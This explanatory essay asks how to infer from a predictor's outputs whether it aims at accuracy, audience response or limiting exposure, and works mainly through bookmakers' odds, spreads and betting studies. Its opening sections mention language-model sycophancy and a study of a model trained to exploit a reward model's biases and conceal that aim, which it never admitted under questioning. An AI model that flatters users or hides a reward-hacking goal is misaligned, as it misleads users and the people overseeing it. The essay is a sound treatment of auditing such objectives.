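# Inferring from its outputs whether a predictive system optimizes accuracy, audience response or exposure

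## What a published prediction can be optimized for

Predictive systems put numbers on uncertain events. A weather service publishes a chance of rain, a bookmaker posts odds on a football match, an election model gives each candidate a probability of winning, and a language model answers a question about next year's prices. Such a number is often the publisher's best estimate, as readers tend to assume, but a publisher may also choose it because it draws readers or bets, or because it limits the harm to the publisher if it turns out wrong. Outsiders rarely see how the publisher chose the number, so they have to work from the predictions, the outcomes, and whatever they can learn about the audience.

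Three publishers might each give the home team a 60% chance of winning tonight, for different reasons. A forecaster who has studied injuries and past results may believe the chance is 60%. A sports website may have a model that gives 55% but print 60% because most of its readers support the home team and click more on good news. A cautious pundit may think the chance is 70% but print 60% because a miss at 70% would bring more complaints. Readers can't distinguish these publishers by the result of the match, since all three gave the same number.

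The forecaster in this example has an accuracy objective, which is to make predictions match outcomes regardless of who reads them. The website seeks audience response, which is what readers or customers do because of a prediction, such as betting, clicking, approving or returning. A related case is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give users the answers they want even when those answers are less accurate. The pundit practices exposure management, choosing predictions to limit the loss, blame or liability if they are wrong.

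These aims overlap a good deal in practice. A website that is always wrong will probably lose its readers, so a publisher seeking clicks has some reason to be accurate. A publisher who fears blame has to forecast how the audience will react. An auditor can tell the objectives apart only in cases where they lead to different predictions, and has to find or create such cases.

### Three meanings of "objective"

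An auditor who concludes that a system "optimizes for engagement" may mean that its designers intended this, that they trained it on a measure of engagement, or that its outputs are what you would expect from a system with that aim. Each of these claims can be true without the others. The designers of a news feed might intend to inform people, but train the feed on clicks because they are easy to count, and end up with outputs that best fit optimizing for alarming headlines.

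*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes the programmers' intended goal from the base objective, which is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible systems. It defines the behavioral objective as the one a system's behavior appears to optimize. More formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by inferring, from the system's observed choices, the reward that would explain them.

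Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so an observer who sees only those mazes has no grounds for preferring either description. A maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would distinguish the two. The 60% forecast is ambiguous in the same way, because more than one objective could have produced it.

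Outputs alone, however many are observed, cannot establish whether a system is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally among options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, and that depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so. Someone who has only the outputs can therefore infer at best a behavioral objective, meaning the one the system appears to pursue. That is enough for many purposes, because a slanted forecast misleads its readers equally whether it comes from a search or from a fixed rule, but it does not show what the designers wanted.

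Experiments on AI models show that a training signal can leave a visible trace in a model's outputs, but also that even a long, correct list of output patterns can omit the aim that connects them. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), changing the training reward changed which of several candidate decision rules a model's behavior most resembled. Rewarding the final outcome produced behavior closest to a rule for planning over the whole task, while rewarding each step separately produced behavior closest to a rule for looking one step ahead. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (an automated grader of answers) and to conceal this aim. A tool that prompts models to describe their own learned behaviors brought out 16 of the model's 52 behaviors across 100 questions, but the model never stated that it was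 optimizing for the grader's scores.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Accuracy is the easiest objective to check from outside because outcomes are usually public. The most familiar check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 home teams, about 60 win.

Calibration alone doesn't show how much a forecaster knows or whether they publish all of it. Suppose that home teams win 60 of 100 matches, and one forecaster gives them a 60% chance every time. An expert gives them an 80% chance in 50 matches, of which they win 40, and a 40% chance in the other 50, of which they win 20. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although the expert knows more. The expert would also be perfectly calibrated if they published 60% for every match for fear of standing out.

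Rewarding the extra knowledge requires a score for each forecast. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. Over the 100 matches, the lazy forecaster averages 0.24 and the expert 0.20.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. By the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by publishing what they really believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. This is easy to verify. Someone who believes 60% and publishes a probability q expects a Brier penalty of

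0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

Suppose a forecaster believes a win is 60% likely, and the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. The expected penalty is 0.24 for publishing 60%, 0.25 for 50% or 70%, and 0.33 for 90%, so hedging and exaggerating both increase it. Scoring rules that favor reporting the true belief in this way are called proper. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty for publishing a probability q is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest when the forecaster announces a certain win. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper rules developed during the 1970s into a principled way of assessing probability forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

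A proper rule only protects honesty if the score is all that the forecaster has at stake. The website and the pundit show what happens otherwise. Let the website, whose model gives 55%, subtract from its Brier penalty a bonus of 0.1q for pleasing home supporters. Leaving out a constant, it minimizes

(q − 0.55)² − 0.1q

and the minimum lies at q = 0.60. Let the pundit, who believes 70%, add a cost for straying from an even chance and minimize

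(q − 0.70)² + (q − 0.50)²

The minimum is again at 0.60. The formulas are arbitrary, but they show how two different distortions can produce the number an honest forecaster would publish. A long record would help distinguish these cases. If the private estimates are sound, home teams should win about 55 of every 100 matches that the website puts at 60%, and about 70 of every 100 that the pundit puts at 60%. Even then, the record would establish only the size of the error, because an honest forecaster with a poor model could make the same one.

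### Odds, spreads and the bookmaker's commission

Bookmakers publish their predictions as prices, and it takes some arithmetic to read a probability off a price. Decimal odds state the total return on a winning bet of one unit, including the stake. American odds with a plus sign give the profit on a bet of 100, and with a minus sign the stake needed to win 100. In a lecture for economics students, Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, uses a baseball game with odds of +104 on Toronto and −122 on Baltimore. The conversion runs as follows:

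- In decimal form, Toronto is 1 + 104/100 = 2.04 and Baltimore is 1 + 100/122 = 1.82.
- The inverses are 1/2.04 = 0.49 and 1/1.82 = 0.55, which add up to 1.04.
- Dividing each inverse by 1.04 gives 0.47 for Toronto and 0.53 for Baltimore.

The inverses of the odds sum to more than one because the odds include the bookmaker's commission. Dividing each inverse by the sum, which bookmakers call the overround, removes the commission and gives implied probabilities of 47% for Toronto and 53% for Baltimore. The bookmaker's expected margin is 1 − 1/1.04, or 3.8% of the money staked.

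This division assumes that the commission leaves bets on either team with the same expected return. Whelan warns that in many betting markets it does not, and that the implied probability is then a poor guide to the true one. Some studies skip the division. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003), for example, uses prices that still contain the commission and sum to slightly more than one.

In American football and basketball, the standard bet uses a point spread, a handicap on the score that makes a bet on either team close to an even chance. In Strumpf's example, the New York Giants are five-point favorites over the Philadelphia Eagles. A bet on the Giants wins if they win by more than five points, and a bet on the Eagles wins if the Giants win by less than five or lose. If the Giants win by exactly five, all bettors get their money back. The handicap is the prediction here, because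 if the chances really are even, five points is roughly the median of the possible margins.

Bettors on the spread typically risk 110 to win 100, so they must win 110 of every 210 bets, or 52.4%, to break even. If two bettors take opposite teams on these terms, the handle, or total amount staked, is 220. The bookmaker pays the winner 210 (the stake of 110 plus 100) and keeps 10. This book is balanced, meaning that the bookmaker makes the same amount whichever team wins. The hold, the share of the handle that a bookmaker keeps when its book is balanced, is 10/220, or about 4.5%.

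Studies express this same profit of 10 in several ways. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, measures bets by what they can win, so the two bets amount to 200 and a balanced book earns 5 per 100 of potential winnings. Strumpf gives 4.8%, which appears to be 10 out of 210, because Strumpf measures volume by what each bettor ends up winning or losing (100 for one and 110 for the other). Half a percentage point is a tenth of the commission, and a reader who compares studies carelessly could mistake it for a difference in how bookmakers behave.

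Official statistics use "hold" in yet another sense. In *Nevada Sports Betting Totals* (2026), compiled by the UNLV Center for Gaming Research from state revenue reports, hold percentage is the share of the money bet that sportsbooks kept. It was 7.45% in 2025 and 5.73% over the period since 1984. These figures depend on luck and pricing as well as commission. They also include parlays, bets that pay only if several picks all win, on which Nevada's books have kept an average of 30.74% since 1992. A figure above 4.5% therefore doesn't by itself show that a bookmaker has departed from a balanced book on ordinary spread bets.

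### Why bookmakers are a good test case

Bookmakers suit this problem unusually well because their prices are public, the outcomes are known within hours or days, and their audience responds with money, which is easier to interpret than a click. However, Whelan (2026) points out in *The Book Balancing Myth* that bookmakers tend not to publish how much they have taken on each contestant. Economists have obtained these figures in several cases, and they have spent decades testing three rival accounts of what the prices are for.

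The balancing account holds that bookmakers move the price until they stand to earn the same whoever wins. In Whelan's example, bettors stake 800 on the tennis player Sabalenka and 200 on her opponent Raducanu, and the bookmaker decides to pay out 950 in either case. That means decimal odds of 950/800 = 1.1875 and 950/200 = 4.75, and a certain profit of 50. Converting these odds in the way shown above gives implied probabilities of 80% and 20%, exactly the players' shares of the money. No estimate of the players' chances has entered, apart from the bettors' own. Under perfect balancing, then, a price that implies 60% reports only that 60% of the money is on that team. (Real bookmakers could at best approximate this, since they cannot change the odds on bets they have already accepted.)

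In the accurate-pricing account, bookmakers estimate the probability of each outcome, add a margin and accept whatever bets arrive. They may lose heavily on a single game but earn their commission on average over many. In the shading account, bookmakers also use what they know about the bettors. In Levitt's example, a bookmaker who knows that local bettors prefer the local team offers worse odds on it. Shading is the resulting gap between the probability a price implies and the true probability. The gap is limited because, if it grew too large, bettors who know the true odds could profit by betting on the other side.

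Levitt set out these three possibilities in 2002. In all of them the firm aims to make money, but its prices fit a different pattern in each: exposure management under balancing, accuracy under accurate pricing, and audience response under shading. Mixtures are also possible. Oxera's *At odds with reality?* (2006), an article from an economics consultancy, suggests that bookmakers use judgment to set the opening price, before any bets come in, and then adjust it to the flow of money.

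In 1967, Lyn Pankoff described the bookmaker as primarily a broker. Versions of that description remain common, although Whelan rejects it outright. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2026) treats odds as prices that an ordinary profit-maximizing firm sets according to how sensitive its customers are to price.

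## What each objective implies for a bookmaker's price

Balancing, accurate pricing and shading are easiest to compare in a bet on the point spread, because both teams carry the same odds and the bookmaker chooses only the handicap. Levitt's model of such a bet has three quantities: the probability p that the favorite covers the spread (wins by more than the handicap), the share f of the money that is on the favorite, and the commission v. A losing bettor loses 1 + v for each unit a winner would collect, so v is 0.1 for bettors who risk 110 to win 100.

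A bet on the favorite loses with probability 1 − p, and a bet on the underdog loses with probability p. The expected share of bets that lose is therefore f(1 − p) + (1 − f)p, or f + p − 2pf. The bookmaker collects 1 + v on each losing unit and pays 1 on each winning unit, which gives an expected profit per unit bet of

(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

If either p or f is one half, the expected profit is v/2, or 5% on the usual terms. A bookmaker who forecasts games well can therefore expect the same profit as one who forecasts bettors well.

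The bookmaker controls p through the handicap. A larger handicap makes it harder for the favorite to cover, which lowers p, and some bettors respond by switching to the underdog, which lowers f. If f(p) describes this response, profit is highest where

(1 − 2f) + (1 − 2p)f′(p) = 0

The first term is the effect of changing p if no bettor reacted. It is negative when most of the money is on the favorite, so lowering p would raise profit. The second term is the effect of bettors switching sides. When p is below 0.5, the bookmaker loses money on each bettor who switches, because that bettor trades a bet at worse than fair odds for one at better than fair odds. At p = 0.5, the bookmaker loses nothing when bettors switch. So if bettors prefer the favorite at a fair spread, the bookmaker can always gain by moving at least slightly away from the accurate price.

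### Three prices for one game

Suppose that 60% of the money would go to the favorite at a fair spread, and that lowering the favorite's chance by one percentage point drives away 2.5 points of that money. Then f(p) = 0.6 + 2.5(p − 0.5), and with v = 0.1 the three pricing policies lead to these results:

| Policy | Favorite's chance of covering (p) | Money on favorite (f) | Profit if favorite covers | Profit if it does not | Expected profit |
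|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pricing | 0.50 | 0.60 | −16% | 26% | 5% |
| Profit maximization | 0.48 | 0.55 | −5.5% | 15.5% | 5.42% |
| Balancing | 0.46 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The most profitable price is halfway between the accurate price and the balancing price, as it is whenever f is a straight line. The profit above 5% is proportional to the price's distance from the accurate price multiplied by the excess of money still on the favorite. That product is zero at the accurate price, where the distance is zero, and at the balancing price, where the excess is zero. Because f is a straight line, the product peaks midway between them.

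Shading and balancing therefore bias the price in the same direction. An auditor who knows only that favorites cover 48% of the time can't tell whether a bookmaker is maximizing profit against this public or balancing the bets of a public half as biased, which would put 55% of its money on the favorite at a fair spread. The auditor could distinguish the two from the split of the money actually bet, since the favorite would attract 55% of it if the bookmaker were maximizing profit and 50% if it were balancing. If the public has no bias, all three policies lead to the same price and the same split of the money, so even complete records of both would not reveal the bookmaker's aim.

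A bookmaker can also mix these policies. One willing to give up a little profit to reduce risk would choose a p between 0.46 and 0.48, and the resulting price would combine shading with exposure management.

Well-informed bettors would profit at the balancing price in this example. Someone who always backs the underdog would win 54% of bets at that price, for an average gain of 3.4 on each 110 staked. At the most profitable price for the bookmaker, they would win 52%, just short of the 52.4% needed to break even. Levitt expects such an opportunity to attract a great deal of money. That money would go on the underdog, and the book would then balance at a smaller handicap. Accurate prices can therefore be a sign of skilled customers, whatever the bookmaker's objective.

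### How a lean becomes profit

Levitt's formula treats the split of the money as unrelated to who wins. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, drops that assumption. Let φ be the profit on a winning stake of 1, which is 10/11 on the usual terms, and let Q be the expected share of the handle on the losing side. The bookmaker keeps Q and pays φ on each unit of the rest, so its expected margin is Q − φ(1 − Q), or

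(1 + φ)Q − φ

To see where Q comes from, take one of the two teams, say the favorite. The shading θ is 0.5 minus its true chance of covering. The lean λ is its average share of the money minus 0.5. The covariance C measures whether it attracts more money in the games where it fails to cover. Dmochowski shows that the margin is then

(1 − φ)/2 + 2(1 + φ)(θλ + C)

The first part is the hold, about 4.55% of the handle. At the most profitable price in the example, θ is 0.02 and λ is 0.05, which adds 0.38 percentage points and brings the margin to 4.93%. The table shows the same profit as 5.42% because Levitt divides by what bettors can win, while Dmochowski divides by what they stake.

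Because shading and lean enter as a product, a lean adds nothing to the bookmaker's expected profit without shading. If every bettor backs the favorite at a fair spread, the bookmaker keeps all the money half the time and pays out 0.909 for each unit staked the other half. It earns 4.55% on average, which is the hold, but its results vary widely from game to game. Shading also adds nothing without a lean, because when the money is evenly split, the bookmaker loses on the other team whatever it gains on the overpriced one.

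The covariance can raise the margin even when prices are right on average. If a team covers half the time and gets 52% of the money in games where it fails to cover but 48% in games where it covers, the bookmaker earns about 8.4% of the handle without any shading. If those percentages are reversed, so that more of the money is on the winning side, the margin falls to about 0.7%. A margin above the hold therefore means that more than half of the money was on the losing side, but it doesn't prove that the bookmaker exploits a known bias.

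The split between shading and covariance also depends on how the auditor groups the games. Suppose the favorite plays at home in half of them, and the bookmaker shades every game as in the example. An auditor who sorts teams into home and away will find that home teams cover half the time and attract half the money, so their average shading and lean are both zero. But home teams get 50.2% of the money when they fail to cover and 49.8% when they cover, so the same 0.38 points of margin now appear as covariance. Dmochowski found a similar effect in baseball data, where an apparent link between money and results disappeared once home favorites and away favorites were separated. Anyone testing for shading has to group the games by whatever trait the public might like, such as being the favorite or having many fans.

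### Balanced books at unequal odds

In many markets the bookmaker changes the odds instead of a handicap, and a balanced book then no longer means equal money on each side. Stark and Cortis prove in *Balancing the book* that a bookmaker knows its profit with certainty if and only if the wagers are in proportion to the probabilities implied by the odds. If contestant i wins, the bookmaker pays out the stakes on i multiplied by the decimal odds on i. These payouts are equal for all contestants only if the stakes are proportional to one divided by the odds, as the implied probabilities are.

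The tennis odds of 1.1875 and 4.75 from the earlier example balance a book with 800 staked on the favorite and 200 on the opponent. If bettors staked 500 on each player, the bookmaker would gain about 406 if the favorite won and lose 1,375 if the opponent did. Whelan (2023) points out in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* that equal stakes remove the risk only when both sides have the same odds. So a lopsided split is not by itself evidence against balancing. An auditor has to compare each side's share of the money with its implied probability, and the lean is the difference between them.

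### A bookmaker who learns from the bets

So far the bookmaker has known both the true probability and how bettors respond to prices. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) studies a bookmaker who has a belief about the event but has to learn about the bettors. The bettors follow the Kelly rule, choosing the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. They bet more the further the price is from their own belief.

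Suppose there is no commission, and the prices of the two outcomes are a and 1 − a. If the bookmaker believes the first outcome has probability g, and the bettors' mean belief is m, the bookmaker's expected profit per unit of a bettor's wealth is

(a − g)(m − a) / (a(1 − a))

This is positive only when the price lies strictly between g and m. If the bookmaker believes 50% and the bettors average 60%, the best price is about 55%, which earns the bookmaker about 1% of the bettors' wealth. The bookmaker earns nothing by setting the price at its own belief of 50%. It also earns nothing at 60%, where the payouts are equal whichever outcome occurs.

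The best price, written as odds in the statistician's sense, a/(1 − a), is the geometric mean of the odds implied by the bookmaker's belief and those implied by the bettors' mean belief. Many pairs of beliefs have the same geometric mean, so the pair can't be inferred from the price. For example, 55% is also roughly the best price for a bookmaker who puts the probability at 45% and faces a public that puts it at 65%.

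Zhu and colleagues simulated 100,000 bettors to compare pricing rules with different aims. Without a commission, the price under a prediction-market rule, designed to collect the bettors' opinions, settled near their average belief. Under a rule designed for profit, it settled between that average and the bookmaker's own belief. When the bookmaker could also charge a commission, a rule for equalizing the money on both sides missed the best possible profit by more than ten times as much as the researchers' learning rule did.

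Disagreement among bettors can distort a price even if they are right on average. In one example, the bookmaker and the average bettor both believe the probability is 50%, but half the bettors hold beliefs spread between 50% and 100% and the other half between 15% and 35%. The most profitable prices are 0.707 and 0.634, which imply a probability of 52.7% for the first outcome. These prices add up to 1.34, which implies a far larger commission than real bookmakers charge. An auditor who looked only for bias in the bettors' average belief would miss the cause of the error in the implied probability.

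### Why longshots may be overpriced

The favorite-longshot bias is a common price error in markets with unequal odds, in which bets on unlikely winners lose more, on average, than bets on favorites. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, sorted the bets available on 84,230 European soccer matches by implied probability. The least likely tenth lost 17% of the money staked and the most likely tenth lost 2%. For 58,112 professional tennis matches, the losses were 23% and 3%. At least three theories explain this pattern without assuming that bettors have a taste for longshots, so the pattern alone doesn't show that bookmakers are exploiting one.

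Whelan and Hegarty attribute favorite-longshot bias to disagreement among bettors combined with weak competition among bookmakers. In an example from Whelan's paper on insiders, the favorite has a 70% chance and bettors' beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 80%, so they are right on average. At fair decimal odds of 1.43 and 3.33, half of them back each side. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, the favorite pays 1.29, and only the 11% of potential bettors who give it at least a 77.7% chance still back it. The longshot pays 3.00, and the 33% who give it at least one chance in three still back it. Demand for the longshot is less sensitive to price, so a bookmaker with some market power takes a larger margin on it. The bookmaker is pricing by audience response, even though the audience is unbiased on average. According to *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, an earlier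 version of Hegarty and Whelan's work, this effect should disappear under strong competition.

Risk aversion can cause the bias even among competing bookmakers. In Whelan's model of competition, bettors again disagree but are right on average, and all stake the same amount. If bookmakers don't mind risk, competition removes the bias, because anyone who overcharged for longshots would lose the business to a rival. But the money is then far from balanced. In one example, the favorite has an 80% chance of winning, bettors' estimates of that chance range from 70% to 90%, and costs and profit take 5% of stakes. The favorite attracts 29% of potential bettors and the longshot 44%, while the rest stay out. Only about 40% of the money is then on the favorite, so the bookmakers would lose heavily if the longshot won.

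To remove this risk, bookmakers would have to offer better odds on the favorite and worse odds on the longshot until the money matched the implied probabilities. In the example, the favorite's implied probability would fall from 80% to 75%. So balancing can misprice a game even when the public's average belief is correct. For a spread bet with an unbiased public, the balancing price was also accurate, but that result depended on both sides having an even chance. Whether balancing misprices a game also depends on how people stake their money. If they are Kelly bettors, as in Zhu and colleagues, and there is no commission, the balancing price equals the mean belief and the longshot bias does not appear.

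Levitt and Whelan disagree about how much bookmakers would pay to avoid such risk. Levitt considers the risk minimal across many games. Whelan replies, in effect, that if the bookmaker dislikes variance and the games are unrelated, the trade-off between risk and return for each game stays the same however many games there are. But if the bookmaker dislikes variance in the average profit rate over many similar games, that variance shrinks as the number of games grows, which favors Levitt's view.

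In the best-known theory, bookmakers have a reason to cut the odds on longshots because of insiders, meaning bettors with better information than the bookmaker. A bookmaker who unknowingly sells a winning bet to an insider loses more on a longshot, because it pays more. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, derived a "square root rule", under which the ratio of two outcomes' prices is the square root of the ratio of their chances of winning. For chances of 70% and 30%, the implied probabilities would be about 60% and 40%.

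Whelan reworked this model and found that insiders have no effect on the ratio. Shin had assumed that ordinary bettors' beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, whatever the true probability. Because those beliefs center on 50%, a larger share of insiders lowers both odds by the same proportion, and the bias comes entirely from disagreement. With more realistic beliefs, Whelan finds that insiders increase the bias only slightly, and that the bookmaker can't make a profit once insiders' share rises above a low level.

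In a separate model, from *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Shin, 1992), the bias does grow with the number of insiders, and researchers have used the model to estimate the share of insider money from odds alone. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) shows that these estimates can be badly wrong because they assume bookmakers pay out as much as they take in. If bookmakers actually earn a margin, the calculation wrongly attributes it to insiders. For an even contest whose inverse odds sum to 1.05, it gives an insider share of 5% when there are no insiders. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 10.7% of the money bet with its sportsbook business in the UK and Ireland in 2022, so the assumption can cause substantial errors in practice.

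The theories are hard to tell apart by price because they can imply nearly the same price. Suppose a favorite has a 70% chance of winning and bettors' beliefs are spread evenly from 60% to 80%. Whelan's formulas give an implied probability of 66.7% for a bookmaker that removes all risk and 68.4% for a monopolist that maximizes profit with no insiders present. The monopolist's ratio of odds is exactly the geometric mean of the accurate ratio and the riskless one, so the most profitable price again falls between the accurate price and the riskless one. A bookmaker that removed all risk would also set a price implying 68.4% if beliefs were spread over about 4.5 points on either side of 70% instead of 10. To distinguish these cases, an auditor would need to know how much bettors disagree, how the money was split, or how the bias changes as competition increases.

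### Price changes as a further clue

How a bookmaker's prices respond to bets may help identify its objective when a single price does not. *Optimal Bookmaking* (Lorig, Zhou and Zou, 2019) models a bookmaker that knows the probabilities and can change prices as bets arrive. If the bookmaker is averse to risk, it responds to bets accumulating on one outcome by raising that price and lowering the prices of the alternatives. If it cares only about expected profit, the bets it already holds don't affect its prices. Under one of the paper's demand rules, the best price for this second bookmaker is the square root of the probability, so it prices an outcome with an even chance at 0.71 regardless of how many bets it has sold on it.

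A bookmaker who is still learning may also move the price after a bet. Whelan notes that bookmakers limit the size of early bets while they find the right price, and that heavy betting on one side can indicate that their estimate is wrong. Moving the price in response serves accuracy. The learning rule of Zhu and colleagues updates prices to increase profit, using bets to learn what the public believes. To identify balancing, an auditor would need price changes that follow the bookmaker's accumulated liability even when the latest bets give no new information about the game or the public.

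How a bookmaker treats its customers is another sign of its objective. *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets* distinguishes bookmakers that take positions from those that balance their books. The latter adjust odds to manage their liabilities and place few restrictions on customers. A skilled bettor poses less risk to a bookmaker with a balanced book.

The table shows the predictions for a bookmaker that consistently pursues one aim and faces a public that leans toward one side or holds differing beliefs.

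| Aim | Price errors | Shares of the money | Price changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (accurate pricing) | Zero on average in every group of games, including those with popular teams or longshots | Can differ widely from the implied probabilities | Follow news and bets that carry information about the game |
| Exposure management (balancing) | Popular sides overpriced by enough to even out the payouts; longshots often overpriced too | Match the implied probabilities | Follow accumulated liability, even without news |
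| Audience response (shading) | Same direction as balancing, but about half as large for the same public if demand is linear | Popular sides keep more money than their implied probabilities | Follow changes in the probability or in demand, but not liability itself |

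## Evidence from prices, betting volumes and results

For decades, researchers who studied sports betting had the prices and the scores but not the bets. Their usual test was whether the point spread predicts the margin of victory. They fitted the line

margin = α + β × spread + error

to a season or more of games and checked whether α was 0 and β was 1. If both hold, the spread is right on average for close games and mismatches alike. Spreads in American football and basketball have mostly passed this test, and economists took that as support for the balancing account. Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, notes that they did so without any data on the volume of bets.

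That inference was a mistake. Balancing bets produces an accurate spread only if the public is unbiased, and a bookmaker who forecasts games well posts an accurate spread without balancing bets. The mistake also affected a larger argument, because economists had cited accurate spreads as evidence that markets pool their participants' knowledge. Paul and Weinbach (2008), in *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, point out that if bookmakers set spreads by forecasting, the accuracy reflects the bookmakers' knowledge rather than the bettors'.

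Humphreys's own data show that a spread can be accurate even when the book is unbalanced. They cover the 2005 to 2008 National Football League (NFL) seasons and include the share of bets on each team, averaged over four online bookmakers. The closing spreads passed the usual test in three of the four seasons. In about nine games out of ten, the bets were so lopsided that the bookmakers stood to lose money on one of the two results.

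### Levitt's contest data

Betting data were scarce, so Levitt used records from a contest. During the 2001–02 NFL season, 285 people each paid an online bookmaker $250 to enter, and picked five games a week against the spread for up to 17 weeks. The bookmaker paid out all the entry fees as prizes, with 60% going to the contestant with the most correct picks. The records contain 19,770 picks on 242 games, or about 80 per game.

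In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one team. The more popular team had 55% of the picks or less in only a fifth of the games, compared with nearly two-thirds if contestants had chosen at random.

Levitt argues that these bettors were easy to predict, so unpredictability doesn't explain why a bookmaker would fail to balance the book. They put 60.6% of their picks on favorites, and 68.2% when the favorite was the visiting team. The size of the spread, the location, the week and the identity of the teams together explained 48% of the variation in the favorite's share of picks. A bookmaker who wanted balance could have used the same information to adjust the spread.

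The more popular a type of pick was, the less often it won:

| Type of team | Share of picks in such games, 2001–02 | Picks that won, 2001–02 | Games in which such teams covered, 1980–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting favorite | 68.2% | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| Home favorite | 56.1% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% | 53.3% |

The last column comes from 4,793 games, which Levitt added because win rates from one season are unreliable. Favorites covered the spread in 48.2% of these games, and they covered at least half the time in only four of the 21 years. Betting against every visiting favorite would have won 53.3% of the time, just above the 52.4% needed to break even.

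From the mix of picks and the rate at which each type of team covers, Levitt estimated that bettors with these preferences win 49.45% of their bets. On bets of 110 to win 100, the bookmaker's expected profit per bet is then

0.5055 × 110 − 0.4945 × 100 = 6.16

compared with 5.00 if bettors win half the time. A win rate about half a point below 50% therefore raises gross profit by 23%. The added risk is modest over a season. Levitt calculates that a bookmaker with 63% of the money on one side of every game, and with that side winning 48% of the time, would lose money in fewer than one season in a hundred.

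The 23% is a projection, not an observed profit. It assumes that bettors' collective preferences contain no information about who will cover, beyond the type of team. The contestants won 50.1% of their picks. A bookmaker taking those picks as bets would have earned 4.79 per bet, slightly less than with a balanced book. Levitt finds only weak evidence that the popular picks reflected real knowledge. Luck is enough to explain the difference, because with two-thirds of the picks on one side of a typical game and only 242 games, chance alone moves the overall win rate by about a percentage point. The contest shows a strong preference for favorites, but it can't show whether a bookmaker would have gained from that preference that season.

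There are other reasons for caution. Contestants paid a fixed fee and risked nothing more on each pick, and the large first prize gave them some reason to choose teams that others avoided. The contest also fixed its spreads on Tuesday but accepted picks until Friday, by which time the real spread had sometimes moved. Most importantly, every pick counted equally. Levitt acknowledges that a few wealthy bettors backing underdogs could have balanced the money at a real bookmaker even though most people preferred favorites. The records from 1980 to 2001 contain no bets, so the explanation for that period depends on bettors having had the same preferences throughout.

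### Tests on real betting shares

Paul and Weinbach answered the main objection in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?* by using data on real-money bets. They recorded the percentage of dollars bet on each team, as published by the bookmaker Sportsbook.com, for all 256 games of the 2006 NFL regular season. They estimated that a home team favored by three points drew about 56% of the money and one favored by seven drew about 61%. A visiting favorite's share was 16 percentage points higher than that of a home favorite with the same spread.

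The bookmaker profited heavily from the imbalance that season. Excluding ties against the spread, at least 70% of the money was on the favorite in 103 games, and the underdog covered in 66 of them (64%). When the favorite drew at least 55% of the money, the underdog covered 57% of the time. Anyone could have read the betting percentages on the website and profited by betting against the public.

But 2006 was an unusually good season for underdogs. In Humphreys's data, favorites covered 42% of the time that year, compared with 55% in 2005, 51% in 2007 and 49% in 2008. Humphreys used the betting shares to simulate what the four bookmakers earned, assuming that bettors staked the same total on every game and the same average amount on each side. If all the bets were at the closing spread, the profit per 100 units bet was:

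| Season | Simulated profit | Profit with a balanced book |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 2007 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2008 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Humphreys concludes in *The Financial Consequences of Unbalanced Betting on NFL Games* that unbalanced betting was profitable and could earn more than a balanced book. Profit averaged about 5.5 points over the four seasons, half a point more than with a balanced book. But profit varied so much between games, with a standard deviation of about 37, that the average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The simulations show that bookmakers can survive with unbalanced books but give little evidence that the imbalance raised profits.

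In professional basketball, bettors behaved similarly, but the results differed. Paul and Weinbach studied 3,625 National Basketball Association (NBA) games from 2004 to 2007, using the number of bets at four bookmakers. Favorites attracted 58% of the bets on average, and visiting favorites attracted about 14 percentage points more than home favorites with the same spread. Underdogs covered the spread 50.7% of the time. Visiting favorites, which were the most popular with bettors, covered slightly more than half the time. Betting against the public didn't make a statistically significant profit at any level of imbalance.

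College sports fall in between. *Sportsbook Behavior in the NCAA Football Betting Market* (Paul and Weinbach, 2009) found signs of shading in college football only where the bettors' bias was clearest, as with visiting favorites and the largest spreads. In other games, each side won about half the time even when the bets were lopsided. In college basketball, favorites again attracted more than half the bets, but the evidence of shading was slight, and simple betting strategies won about half the time.

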